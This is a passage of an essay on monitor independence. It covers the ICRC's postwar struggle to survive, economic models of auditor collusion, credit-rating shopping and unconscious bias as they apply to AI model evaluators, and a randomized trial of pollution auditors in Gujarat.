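But lack of money alone would probably have kept the ICRC in a minor role. In October 1945 it had only enough money to operate for about two months. Its largest wartime operation, relief for Allied prisoners in Germany, had also ended because the prisoners had gone home. If Pictet's figure of three billion francs is right, that relief was worth about 700 million dollars at the wartime exchange rate, or roughly a fifth of UNRRA's total cost. Once their own men were free, the Allied powers no longer needed to send food through Geneva.

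The ICRC's neutrality marginalised it further. UNRRA could at first help only people from Allied countries. In late 1944, after appeals from Jewish organisations, it extended its help to German Jews and others persecuted by the enemy, but not to ethnic Germans. The ICRC's principles required it to help people according to need. Bugnion (1995), in *From the end of the Second World War*, writes that the ICRC gave priority to those who could expect little from the Allied agencies: German prisoners of war, ethnic Germans uprooted from central and eastern Europe, and civilians in Germany itself.

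It is also doubtful that the ICRC had ever led the field in civilian relief. Bugnion, a deputy director at the ICRC when he wrote, calls the Red Cross "without doubt the foremost international humanitarian organization" at the end of both world wars, but he means the whole movement, including National Societies with far more members and money than the Committee in Geneva. The ICRC itself stood out for visiting prisoners, passing on news of them and getting parcels to them, and UNRRA took over none of that.

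### The campaign to abolish the Committee

The threat to the ICRC's mandate was more serious and had much more to do with the organization's war record. The Soviet government demanded that the ICRC be abolished. Within the Red Cross movement, the Soviet society, with Yugoslav support, proposed transferring the ICRC's functions to the League of Red Cross Societies, which the victorious countries dominated. Others wanted the movement's international conference to elect a commission that would sit above both the ICRC and the League.

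The accusers blamed the ICRC for its silence about the concentration camps and for the fate of Soviet prisoners of war, more than half of whom died in German captivity. Blaming it for the prisoners' fate was partly unfair, because Germany had kept ICRC delegates out of the camps for Soviet soldiers, but its silence about the concentration camps was much harder to defend.

The ICRC's post-war work then made matters worse. In its short official account, *1945-1965*, the ICRC recalls that critics accused it of doing too little for the victims of the Holocaust and spending too much time on civilians in the defeated countries. Bugnion describes the aid to Germans immediately before turning to the Soviet demand for the ICRC's abolition, as if the aid had been the main provocation. This explanation is comfortable for an ICRC official, because the organisation is supposed to help unpopular victims.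 But the aid would have looked far less suspicious if the ICRC had spoken up for the Jews a few years earlier.

The Red Cross's leaders gave critics other reasons for doubt. Carl Burckhardt, who had inspected Dachau in 1935, had become president. Samuel Moyn, a Yale historian who reviewed Steinacher's book, reports that Burckhardt opposed the Nuremberg trials and called them "Jewish revenge". Red Cross officials also tried to whitewash the record of Ernst von Weizsäcker, a senior diplomat of the Nazi period, during his trial.

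The travel papers that the ICRC issued to refugees from February 1945 did the most lasting damage. According to the Jewish Journal's review, thousands of former collaborators and SS men obtained them. Among these men were Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, and Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor. Burgess (2023) notes in *NGOs and Refugee Relief at a Crossroads*, a thesis based partly on the ICRC's archives, that both used their papers to escape to Argentina.

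Dependence on Germany cannot explain this episode, because after May 1945 no German government could expel delegates or stop parcels. Careless checking may account for some of the papers. There may also be a less innocent explanation, since Steinacher describes Burckhardt as a fierce anti-communist who had seen Nazi Germany as a bulwark against communism. In either case, the fault lay with the ICRC in Geneva. The papers are also a poor explanation for the abolition campaign, because Eichmann did not reach Argentina until 1950, after the ICRC had secured its legal position.

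Meanwhile the ICRC was running out of money. The publisher's summary of the ICRC's *History of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Volume III* describes it as "morally weakened and on the verge of bankruptcy". Money was short partly because its expected donors had lost the war. The Swiss authorities had frozen German funds, and Burgess adds that Britain and the United States blocked a ten-million-franc gift from Emperor Hirohito of Japan. That gift would have covered ten months of spending at the ICRC's 1945 rate. Instead the ICRC went heavily into debt in Switzerland, which tied it more closely to the country whose influence its critics already distrusted.

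### Why the reformers gave up

Complaints about the ICRC's all-Swiss membership were much older than the Nazi regime. In 1867 the Committee had proposed that a council with one member for each military power replace it. It changed its mind after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, when the National Societies on the two sides attacked each other so bitterly that the Committee could not bring the societies together again for thirteen years. In 1887 Imperial Russia proposed a committee with one member from each National Society, but a large majority voted against it. As Bugnion (1995) recounts in *The composition of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, Russia tried again in 1897 and 1899, and the founding of the League in 1919 brought another challenge.

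The critics of 1945 were making an old argument. The Red Cross's wartime record strengthened it, but some of them would probably have made it anyway.

Bernadotte was the most credible reformer. In the summer of 1946 he told a Red Cross conference in Geneva that the Committee would have more authority if it represented National Societies from many countries. Under his plan, the movement's international conference would elect the members, and in wartime citizens of neutral countries would replace members whose countries were at war. He had discussed the Committee's future with the American Red Cross beforehand. Bernadotte said he had never wanted to dissolve the Committee, and he thought its wartime work had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, perhaps millions. He called the eastern countries' accusations against it "highly exaggerated".

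Delegates quickly saw that the Committee would have to change its membership at the outbreak of war, just when people most needed it. A Canadian delegate called the result a "kaleidoscopic organization". Bugnion adds that a country might stay out of a war at first and then join it, as Italy did in 1940, so a neutral member might not stay neutral.

A regional Red Cross conference in Belgrade in September 1947 changed Bernadotte's mind. The Russian delegate made accusations against Red Cross organisations in Sweden and elsewhere, and when someone asked for an investigation, another representative answered that this was unnecessary because the Russian delegate's statements must be true. Bernadotte concluded that many societies did not share his belief in keeping politics out of the Red Cross, and that the movement needed a completely neutral body above them. He still wanted a separate coordinating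 organisation with members from several countries, but he now thought the Committee should stay Swiss.

Moyn explains the Swedish bid differently, as essentially a turf war between two neutral countries. In his account, Sweden lost because gunmen killed Bernadotte in 1948 in Jerusalem, where he was working as a United Nations mediator. The two countries were indeed rivals, but Sweden had also come out of the war with the better reputation, and this encouraged the bid even if Switzerland's conduct was not the main reason for it.

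The assassination, though, came too late to explain why the Swedish challenge failed. Bernadotte had already given his reasons for changing his mind in print. In August 1948, a month before his death, he chaired the international Red Cross conference in Stockholm. JDC Archives' *New Book on the International Committee of the Red Cross*, another summary of Steinacher's findings, dates the end of the challenge to that meeting. Bernadotte might have pressed for his coordinating body if he had lived, but he was no longer trying to replace the Committee.

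Bugnion argues that a multinational committee would have brought the Cold War into its own meetings and been unable to act. As an ICRC official, he has an obvious interest in defending the Swiss arrangement, which he elsewhere calls "the best possible system imaginable". But Bernadotte, who had proposed the alternative, supports him on this point. Bernadotte's evidence is more persuasive than Bugnion's because he had to admit that he had been wrong.

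The ICRC also tried to delay any decision about its composition until governments had adopted new Geneva Conventions. Bugnion writes that this was its first concern. The League, which disliked the idea of a commission with authority over both organizations, was an ally.

### Palestine and the Geneva Conventions

While it waited, the ICRC needed to show that it was still useful, and the war in Palestine gave it the chance. When Britain announced in September 1947 that it would withdraw, the ICRC made modest plans to take over three hospitals. Its delegates estimated that this would cost £30,000 for six months, but the request was later cut to £8,000. Then fighting drove more than 700,000 Palestinians from their homes. The United Nations could not yet run such a large relief operation, so it turned to the ICRC, the League and an American Quaker organisation. Within about a year the ICRC was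 providing food, shelter and medical care to nearly 400,000 people.

Burgess argues that this work restored both the ICRC's finances and its standing. Bugnion writes that the ICRC publicised its delegates' work in Palestine as widely as it could, to show what war victims would lose if the organisation ceased to exist. Its leaders evidently believed its survival was at stake.

Palestine also helps show how much the ICRC's war record limited its later work. Few people had more reason to distrust the ICRC than Jewish leaders in 1948, yet it worked between the two sides, protecting hospitals and prisoners and carrying family news. Bugnion reports that the belligerents in the later Arab-Israeli wars generally accepted this role too. They could accept it without forgiving the ICRC, because each side had people held by the other and needed someone to visit them.

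In 1950 a new United Nations agency took over the relief work from the ICRC and its partners. The Quakers had to hand over their share too, although nobody suspected them of being soft on Nazi Germany. As in 1943, governments preferred to use their own agency once they had one.

The Geneva Conventions mattered more in the long run. In February 1945, the ICRC announced that it was consulting on a revision. It wanted the treaties to protect civilians in enemy hands and victims of civil wars, and to include a monitoring system in which it would take part. It consulted the National Societies in 1946 and government experts in 1947. The Stockholm conference approved its drafts in 1948, and on 12 August 1949 a diplomatic conference in Geneva adopted four Conventions. They covered the wounded and sick on land; the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea; prisoners of war; and civilians.

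The new law filled part of the gap that Pictet later cited in defence of the ICRC's wartime conduct. The civilian Convention dealt mainly with people in the power of an enemy, so it would have protected a French civilian deported to Germany but not a German Jew sent to Dachau by his own government in peacetime. The Conventions also recognised the ICRC by name and confirmed its right of initiative, which had previously rested largely on its own statutes. A government could still refuse a request to visit, but the ICRC now had firmer grounds for making one.

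During the negotiations, France proposed a High Committee of thirty eminent people, including Nobel Peace Prize winners, to protect war victims when no neutral state could do so. The French worried that a future world war might leave no neutral states. They insisted that they did not want to duplicate the ICRC, though the plan would have moved much of the ICRC's work to the new committee. When someone asked where the committee would meet if every country was at war, the French delegate suggested internationalised territory. The conference recommended further study, and France dropped the idea after few governments answered its inquiries in 1950.

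The Soviet Union had called for the ICRC's abolition, but it and its allies joined the Conventions, which gave the ICRC a recognised role. The National Societies now found it difficult to attack the ICRC, because their own standing partly depended on the same treaties that had endorsed it.

### The vote in Toronto

The movement still had to approve new statutes, which kept the Committee Swiss and let it choose its own members. It made the decision at the international conference in Toronto in August 1952, during the Korean War. The verbatim proceedings (International Red Cross, 1952) record the Communist delegations' arguments. General Slavin of the Soviet Red Cross spoke of the "so-called I.C.R.C." and described it as the political instrument of one side. The Czechoslovak delegate cited the Committee's activities at Theresienstadt. The Romanian delegate said that the Committee's delegates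 had seen Hitler's camps without denouncing the crimes there and had issued false papers to "criminals, torturers and hitlerites".

These charges were serious, and much of their factual basis has since been confirmed. But the Czechoslovak and Romanian delegates both immediately went on to accuse the ICRC of covering up crimes by the other side in Korea. In the same debate, Slavin did not mention the Second World War. He objected to the ICRC's supposed partisanship and to its position above the League.

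The delegations from the rest of the world were not persuaded. New Zealand's delegate called any attack on the ICRC "a dagger pointed at the heart of Red Cross". A joint meeting of the movement's governing boards, in which governments had no vote, approved the statutes by 53 votes to 7. The next day the full conference, in which governments did vote, adopted them by 70 to 17, according to the International Red Cross' *Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1952). The share of votes against rose from about 12 to about 20 per cent when governments took part. Attendance may have differed between the meetings, but the figures fit a dispute that was mainly between states.

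Earlier that afternoon the conference had also passed a resolution supporting the ICRC by 65 votes to 15. The Swedish Red Cross had proposed it, six years after its president had asked for a different kind of Committee.

### Shut out of Communist wars

Winning the vote did not get ICRC delegates into North Korea. Paul Ruegger, the ICRC's president since 1948, had travelled to China to ask for help gaining access, without success. Because the North Korean government rejected its offers, the ICRC could work only in areas held by the United Nations forces. Communist delegates in Toronto then cited this as proof that it served one side.

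If a monitor needs each party's permission to visit and only one agrees, the monitor's visits and reports will cover only that party. The party that refused can then cite the imbalance as evidence of bias, and outsiders who don't know about the refusal may well believe the accusation.

The pattern continued for decades. The ICRC could not help French prisoners in the Indochina war, United Nations soldiers captured in Korea, or Americans held by North Vietnam. It could do little for civilians in those wars either. Bugnion blames Communist ideology, which he says left no room for neutrality between capitalism and its enemies. Again, he is an ICRC official explaining why others rejected it, and ideology is a more flattering reason than the organization's wartime record.

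Several facts still support him. Relations with Moscow had cooled before the war, and Bernadotte mentions that the ICRC's permanent delegate there stayed only until 1938. The accusations after 1945 also went well beyond the ICRC. At the Geneva conference of 1946, a Yugoslav representative alleged that Red Cross societies in neutral countries had helped to export weapons during the war. Bernadotte thought that eastern European speakers were confusing Red Cross societies with their governments. If he was right, the ICRC would have faced some hostility simply because it came from a neutral capitalist country.

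Communist governments also made exceptions when the ICRC could do something for them. It worked in Hungary during the uprising of 1956. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United Nations looked for inspectors to check Soviet ships for missiles and settled on the ICRC by a process of elimination. The ICRC agreed on condition that the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba all consented. It had begun recruiting inspectors when the ships turned back.

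The clearest change came in 1979. In January, Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and installed a government that only the Soviet Union and its allies recognised. Cambodia was in ruins, and Vietnam soon saw that it could not rebuild the country alone. The Vietnamese and Cambodian governments reluctantly let in the ICRC and UNICEF, whose joint operation drew 99 per cent of its resources from the West. When China and Vietnam fought a short war that February, the ICRC visited prisoners on both sides and helped send them home.

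The ICRC's record from the 1940s was the same as before, but by then Cambodia needed food, and China and Vietnam each held soldiers from the other side, much as Germany and the Western Allies had in the Second World War. Memories of Theresienstadt are therefore unlikely to have been the main reason for the earlier refusals. They still gave the Communist governments a powerful argument, and Czechoslovak delegates may have been sincere in making it. The ICRC's later conduct also added to the distrust. Bugnion concedes that it never distanced itself clearly enough from the West over issues such as the American bombing of Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia.

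### Did suspicion displace the ICRC?

The claim is wrong about relief. The Allies had designed UNRRA before the accusations began, and they would have wanted to control that much money even if the ICRC had behaved perfectly. Private rivals did not quickly fill the gap either. The ICRC's *1945-1965* dates the problem of competition from other humanitarian organisations to the Biafran war in Nigeria, more than twenty years after the camps were liberated.

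The claim is more accurate about the mandate. The ICRC's war record helped turn an old complaint about Swiss control into a campaign to abolish the ICRC, which took the threat seriously enough to plan its diplomacy and publicity around it. But it kept its role and gained a stronger legal position than it had in 1939. According to its official history, the recovery took about ten years. That is the ICRC's own judgement, but JDC Archives, drawing on Steinacher's much more critical account, also concludes that the ICRC stayed at the head of the Red Cross network.

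The ICRC's recovery is weaker evidence of trust than it might seem. The ICRC did not publish a full reckoning with its past in the 1940s, and it did not open its files to an outside historian until the 1980s. Governments kept it largely because they expected more wars, wanted someone to visit their captured soldiers, and could not agree on a replacement. An accounting firm's clients, by contrast, can move to a competitor, as Arthur Andersen's did when it collapsed in 2002. Bugnion warned in 1995 that the lack of a replacement no longer protected the ICRC and its sister organisations, because others had become competent enough to take over from them.

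## Why payment and access can bend a report: the theory

The ICRC kept quiet about a government that did not pay it, and company auditors have approved false accounts for paying clients. The same calculation can explain both cases. A monitor weighs what he would lose by reporting unwelcome findings against the risk of being caught hiding them. Economists have built several models on this idea. Some psychologists reply that monitors seldom calculate, so threatening them with punishment leaves most of the problem unsolved.

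### The price of silence

The standard model has three parties, which Tirole calls the principal, the supervisor and the agent in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). Suppose a landowner who lives abroad hires a foreman to tell her whether her builders are slow because the ground is hard or because they are idle. Idle builders can pay the foreman to blame the ground. Tirole's central theme is that such coalitions can greatly reduce supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top. In an audit, the public or the investors are the principal, the monitor is the supervisor and the watched party is the agent.

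In its simplest form, the condition for a monitor to hide bad news is:

B > q × L

B is what the monitor gains by hiding the finding instead of reporting it, q is the chance that someone later discovers this, and L is the monitor's loss if they do, such as a fine or the loss of a job or other clients. Suppose the builders offer £500, and the foreman has a 10 per cent chance of losing a job worth £4,000 to him. His expected loss is £400, so he takes the money. If the landowner visits more often and the chance rises to 20 per cent, his expected loss is £800 and he tells her the truth.

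The landowner could also promise the foreman a larger reward for proving that the builders are idle than the builders could offer him to hide it. But this works only if the person who wants the truth also controls the monitor's pay. Investors do not usually pay a company's auditor directly, and the public does not pay an AI evaluator.

Tirole assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it, and that the supervisor and the party it watches will keep a bargain no court would enforce. The first assumption is fairly reasonable for a laboratory that keeps records of its tests. The second is often unnecessary, because an auditor that wants to be chosen again next year has a reason to please the client even if the client promises nothing.

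A monitor can also agree not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. This is probably safer for both of them than suppressing a finding, since a supervisor who never inspected has no finding to hide. An audit contract that leaves out the most worrying tests could have much the same effect without a bribe.

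### Future fees and future access

Even an auditor who hasn't been bribed may have a lot to lose by annoying a client. The usual starting point is DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) and her companion paper of the same year. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her argument step by step. An auditor has to learn a new client's business, so the first year's audit costs more than later ones. Competing auditors bid less than the first year will cost them and expect to recover the loss from later fees. If an auditor loses £50,000 in the first year and expects to earn £20,000 above cost in each of the next five, the client can deprive him of £100,000 by leaving after the first audit.

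DeAngelo argued that the same kind of profit can also keep an auditor honest. An auditor who covers up for one client risks losing all the others if the truth comes out, because nobody would trust his reports anymore. His other clients are therefore a sort of "collateral bond". A firm with a hundred clients has much more to lose than a firm with three, so DeAngelo expected large firms to be more independent.

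Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall in this way. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) also point out, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, that a large firm may be able to do without any one client, but the partner in charge of that client's account may have built a career on it. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, audited Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but people at the top of the firm overruled that group's recommendations on Enron.

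An AI evaluator is unlikely to have a hundred clients, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. An evaluator that loses one of them as a client may lose much of its work. With so few clients, its "collateral bond" is small.

These models deal with fees, but lost access fits into the same condition. For a monitor who fears that a bad report will end the relationship, the gain from hiding it is:

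B = r × (F + A)

In this version, r is how much more likely the watched party is to end the relationship after a bad report than after a clean one. F is the future profit the monitor would lose if the relationship ended, and A is the value the monitor places on the other work it can do only while the watched party gives it access. An ordinary company auditor has a large F and a small A. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its F is roughly zero, but it needs their cooperation to test their unreleased models. For the ICRC in 1942, F was also zero, and A included visits and parcels for hundreds of thousands of prisoners of war.

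Removing the fees therefore makes a monitor independent only if A is small. Access may be the harder problem, because it puts pressure on conscientious people. A delegate who would have refused a bribe from the SS might still have kept quiet so that food would keep reaching the prisoners. Donors can also replace lost fees, but they can't grant access to a camp or model that someone else controls.

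The watched party's needs also matter, because they determine r. Germany had something to lose by shutting delegates out of the camps for Western soldiers, but not by shutting them out of Dachau. If an AI developer could not sell a model without an outside report, it would lose more by throwing an evaluator out, though it might still look for a more lenient one.

### What a pass tells the reader

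Suppose that one AI system in five is unsafe, and that an honest auditor flags 90 per cent of the unsafe systems and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 are unsafe. The auditor flags 180 of these and 40 of the 800 safe ones. He passes the other 780, including 20 unsafe ones, so a passed system has about a 2.6 per cent chance of being unsafe.

Now suppose that the auditor suppresses each flag with probability c and passes the system instead. The chance that a passed system is unsafe becomes:

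(0.02 + 0.18c) / (0.78 + 0.22c)

The top line is the share of all systems that are unsafe and pass, and the bottom line is the share that pass.

| Share of flags suppressed (c) | Systems passed, out of 1,000 | Unsafe systems among them | Chance that a passed system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 780 | 20 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 802 | 38 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 890 | 110 | 12.4% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

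If the auditor suppresses every flag, every system passes, and the chance that a passed system is unsafe is still the original one in five. Suppressing even one flag in ten nearly doubles the risk that remains after a pass. A hospital that would accept at most a 5 per cent chance of buying an unsafe system should stop relying on the auditor once it suppresses about 11 per cent of flags.

When the auditor suppresses some of his flags, readers see fewer warnings, but the remaining flags are as reliable as before. About 82 per cent of flagged systems are unsafe whether he suppresses none of his flags or half of them, because he hides correct and mistaken flags at the same rate.

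In practice readers do not know c and have to estimate it. Suppose the hospital thinks the auditor is equally likely to be honest or to suppress everything. Its average estimate of c is then 0.5, and only that average matters for judging a single report in this example. The hospital should therefore put the risk after a pass at 12.4 per cent and refuse to buy. If the auditor is honest, the true figure is 2.6 per cent and the hospital has turned down a system that meets its limit.

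Independence in fact depends on the true c, while independence in appearance depends on the c that an informed reader would estimate. An honest auditor who looks dependent therefore suffers, and so does the developer of a safe system, because it has paid for a report that persuades few people.

A run of passes makes this worse. An honest auditor in the example passes 78 per cent of systems, so he would pass ten in a row only about 8 per cent of the time. An auditor who suppresses every bad finding would always pass all ten. After ten passes, a reader who began with even odds should be about 92 per cent sure that the auditor is suppressing his findings, though he may be honest and have had ten careful clients.

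The example assumes that the share of unsafe systems is known, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for frontier AI. It also assumes that the auditor hides serious and trivial findings equally often. A developer gains more from hiding the serious ones, so real suppression could be less frequent than the example suggests but more dangerous.

### Shopping for a favourable report

A watched party may be able to get a misleading report without influencing any auditor. Suppose a developer hires two honest auditors whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes only the report it prefers. Each auditor wrongly passes 10 per cent of unsafe systems, so 19 per cent of unsafe systems get at least one pass. The chance that a system with a published pass is unsafe rises from 2.6 per cent with one audit to about 4.5 per cent with two. If the developer had to publish both reports, a system that passed twice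 would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. The second audit therefore leaves the public much better informed or worse informed, depending on who decides what to publish.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) studies this problem among credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely an investment is to default. The company selling the investment usually pays for the rating. In the paper's model, an agency sets a fee, examines the investment and proposes a rating, and the seller pays only if it wants the rating published. Since no seller pays for a bad rating, an honest agency earns nothing when it finds a bad investment.

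The agency inflates the rating when its fee is larger than the expected damage to its reputation, which is the same condition as for collusion. The chance of discovery is the accuracy of the agency's own assessment multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. If the assessment is 90 per cent accurate and half of bad investments default, an inflated rating has a 45 per cent chance of being discovered. The agency then gains by inflating whenever the fee exceeds 45 per cent of the future profits it would lose if discovered. In a boom, fewer investments default, so an inflated rating is less likely to be discovered. More investors also take ratings at face value, so sellers will pay more for a good one. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect ratings to be worst in booms, and expect agencies to be more lenient with large and repeat customers.

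Competition between rating agencies doesn't necessarily help. Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies serve the market less well than one under a wide range of conditions. A second rating could give investors more information, but it also gives the seller another chance to get a flattering rating to show to trusting investors.

Sceptical readers can correct for only some of this. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) presents a model in which investors who know that a rating exists assume the worst if the seller does not publish it, so the seller has to publish. Shopping works when investors can't tell how many agencies the seller approached. They may allow for the bias correctly on average and still make worse decisions, because they can't tell which ratings to distrust.

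To deal with both problems, Bolton and colleagues would require sellers to pay before they see the rating and every rating a seller orders to be published. Upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate the rating, and compulsory publication stops the seller from hiding a bad one. They admit that an agency that has already been paid may not work very hard, so somebody would also have to check its methods.

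### When reputation is enough

Rating agencies have long told their critics that inflating ratings would be foolish, because their business depends on investors' trust. The argument has some force. Simunic and Stein mention that companies often replaced a satisfactory local accountant with a well-known national firm when they first sold shares to the public. A company with sound accounts may well be willing to pay more for an auditor whom strangers will believe.

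Cole and Cooley (2014) argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation is enough to keep ratings sound even though the seller pays for them. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), however, find in *Rating the raters* that reputation restrains an agency only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products, such as bundles of risky mortgages. An agency with plenty of other business would risk all of it by lying about the mortgages. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and when its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings.

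The most trusted agency is the most tempted to inflate its ratings. Investors give little weight to a good rating from an agency they distrust, so a seller has little reason to pay for one. An agency can make the most money by rating honestly until investors trust it, then selling inflated ratings. Applied to AI, this suggests that a good record is a weak guarantee of honest reports from an evaluator that earns most of its income from testing frontier models.

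Whether reputation works depends above all on whether readers eventually learn the truth. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can tell for certain whether the agency lied, which they call "somewhat extreme". Their main model also treats the damage to the agency's reputation as a fixed amount, though their result about competition still holds when they relax this assumption. A bond at least has a repayment date, whereas an unsafe AI system may do no visible harm for years, or do harm that nobody can trace to a test the evaluator left out. If so, q is close to zero and even a very valuable reputation offers little protection.

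An auditor can try to earn trust sooner by publishing bad news. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) model agencies that issue ratings nobody ordered. An unfavourable unsolicited rating shows investors that the agency can resist inflating its ratings, just as a single flag in the example above would prove that the auditor does not suppress everything. But in their model, such ratings also let agencies charge more, because companies fear a bad rating if they refuse to buy one. Harsh reports are therefore only partial evidence of integrity. An AI evaluator would also find them hard to produce without the developer's help, except for models that anyone can already use.

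### Bias without a decision

All of these models assume that the monitor knows what he has found and decides whether to report it. But Moore and colleagues think most auditors who approve bad accounts believe the accounts are acceptable. People who want to reach a conclusion, including professionals, tend to notice the evidence for it and look harder for flaws in the evidence against it. Auditors may be especially prone to this because they usually judge figures that the client has prepared, and people are more willing to approve somebody else's slanted proposal than to make one of their own.

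The bias can grow in small steps, a process Moore and colleagues call "moral seduction". In the first year, an auditor allows an accounting method that is barely permissible. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor could object only by questioning his own earlier judgement. In the third, he approves something that clearly breaks the rules and hopes the client will correct it. By the fourth, the two are conspiring to hide what they did before, which the auditor would probably have refused to do at the start.

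An auditor in the early stages of this process doesn't think he is hiding anything, so he never compares B with q × L, and a bigger fine will do little to change his mind. An auditor who does see the danger may still give too little weight to the penalty. If he objects, he will certainly disappoint people he works with every day and may lose the client, whereas punishment for staying silent is uncertain and perhaps years away. Moore and colleagues note that people facing a sure loss often prefer to gamble on a larger one.

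Disclosing a conflict of interest does not reliably solve the problem either. Readers who know about the conflict find it hard to judge how much to discount the advice, and some advisers may feel freer to slant their advice after disclosing it.

Readers can't tell from a monitor's published record whether it is biased or colluding. Suppose a biased auditor in the earlier example unintentionally misses half of what a careful one would flag. He passes 890 systems, 110 of them unsafe, which is the same result as an auditor who deliberately suppresses half his flags. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. Bias mostly reduces the chance of discovery, while collusion mostly reduces the chance of reporting.

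Private papers sometimes help distinguish bias from a deliberate bargain. In its instructions to Colonel Favre, the ICRC dismissed the rumours about the camps before he had seen Dachau, which looks more like bias. The decision of October 1942 fits the economists' calculation better, since Committee members knew what they were withholding and feared how Germany might react if they disclosed it.

The theory of unconscious bias is hard to confirm from auditors' records. When the SEC held hearings in 2000 on auditors who also sold consulting services to their clients, the industry pointed out that nobody had identified an audit that consulting had tainted. Moore and colleagues reply that an unconsciously biased auditor would leave no incriminating memo, because he has no corrupt intent to record. This is true, but an unbiased auditor would leave no memo either, so its absence isn't evidence for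 the theory. Experiments provide better evidence. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), for example, participants seem to have believed their own slanted judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective.

Critics also questioned whether the case was strong enough to justify reform. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was the greater risk. But they had conceded in their own review of the research that only indirect evidence existed on whether the client's power to hire and fire auditors made audits worse.

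The two accounts disagree about fines but agree more on some other remedies. Moore and colleagues would give an auditor a fixed term, perhaps five years, during which the client could not dismiss him, and would then make the client change firms. For a calculating auditor, this brings r close to zero until the term ends. For a biased one, it limits how long he has to grow close to the client and defend his past decisions. Independently checking a sample of his results should also help in both cases, because a second measurement can expose a wrong answer whether or not the auditor knew it was wrong.

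## What experiments show when the auditor's paymaster is changed

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of this kind of checking, combined with several other reforms, on working auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state's pollution regulator helped with the trial.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

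In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the more polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report the readings to the regulator. An auditor could lose his licence for a false report, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, and proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the trial, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the readings.

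The trial covered all 473 factories that had to file these audits in two regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

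Near the end of the second year, the colleges did the same back-checks at factories under the ordinary system, whose auditors did not expect them. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the back-checks were over it. The auditors had also reported 73 per cent of the factories as just below the limit, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Many auditors had evidently made up readings that were low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

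Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a clean reading was false | at least 34% | at least 8% |

The last row is calculated from the other two, assuming that auditors never reported a breach where the colleges found none. If they sometimes did, more of the clean readings were false. Under the ordinary system, the chance that a factory was in breach was 44 per cent, and a clean reading lowered this only to about 34 per cent. Under the new system, a clean reading lowered it from 38 per cent to about 8.

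Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the factory, so the difference was not simply due to better auditors signing up for the new system.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The regulator seldom took severe action over small breaches, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore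 reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish it.

### Which part of the reform mattered?

The researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid him, how much he earned and whether anyone checked his work, all at the same time, so the trial can't show that payment by the client was the main problem. In the collusion condition, random assignment and pooled pay reduced what an auditor gained by hiding a bad reading, while back-checks raised his chance of being caught. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. A factory that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if a pool paid the bill. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee without visiting the factory.

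Two results give some indication of what individual parts of the new system did. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. The late round of back-checks was the first to include factories under the ordinary system. During that round, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately on factories that paid them directly, though not on factories under the new system. Duflo and colleagues think these firms had realised that the colleges might now check any factory. They call the evidence tentative, but it suggests that checking can help even when the client still pays the auditor.

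The ordinary system's three-year limit on auditors resembles the compulsory rotation that some psychologists recommend for company auditors, but it did not stop the false reporting. A factory could drop an auditor before the three years were up, so the limit gave him no protection.

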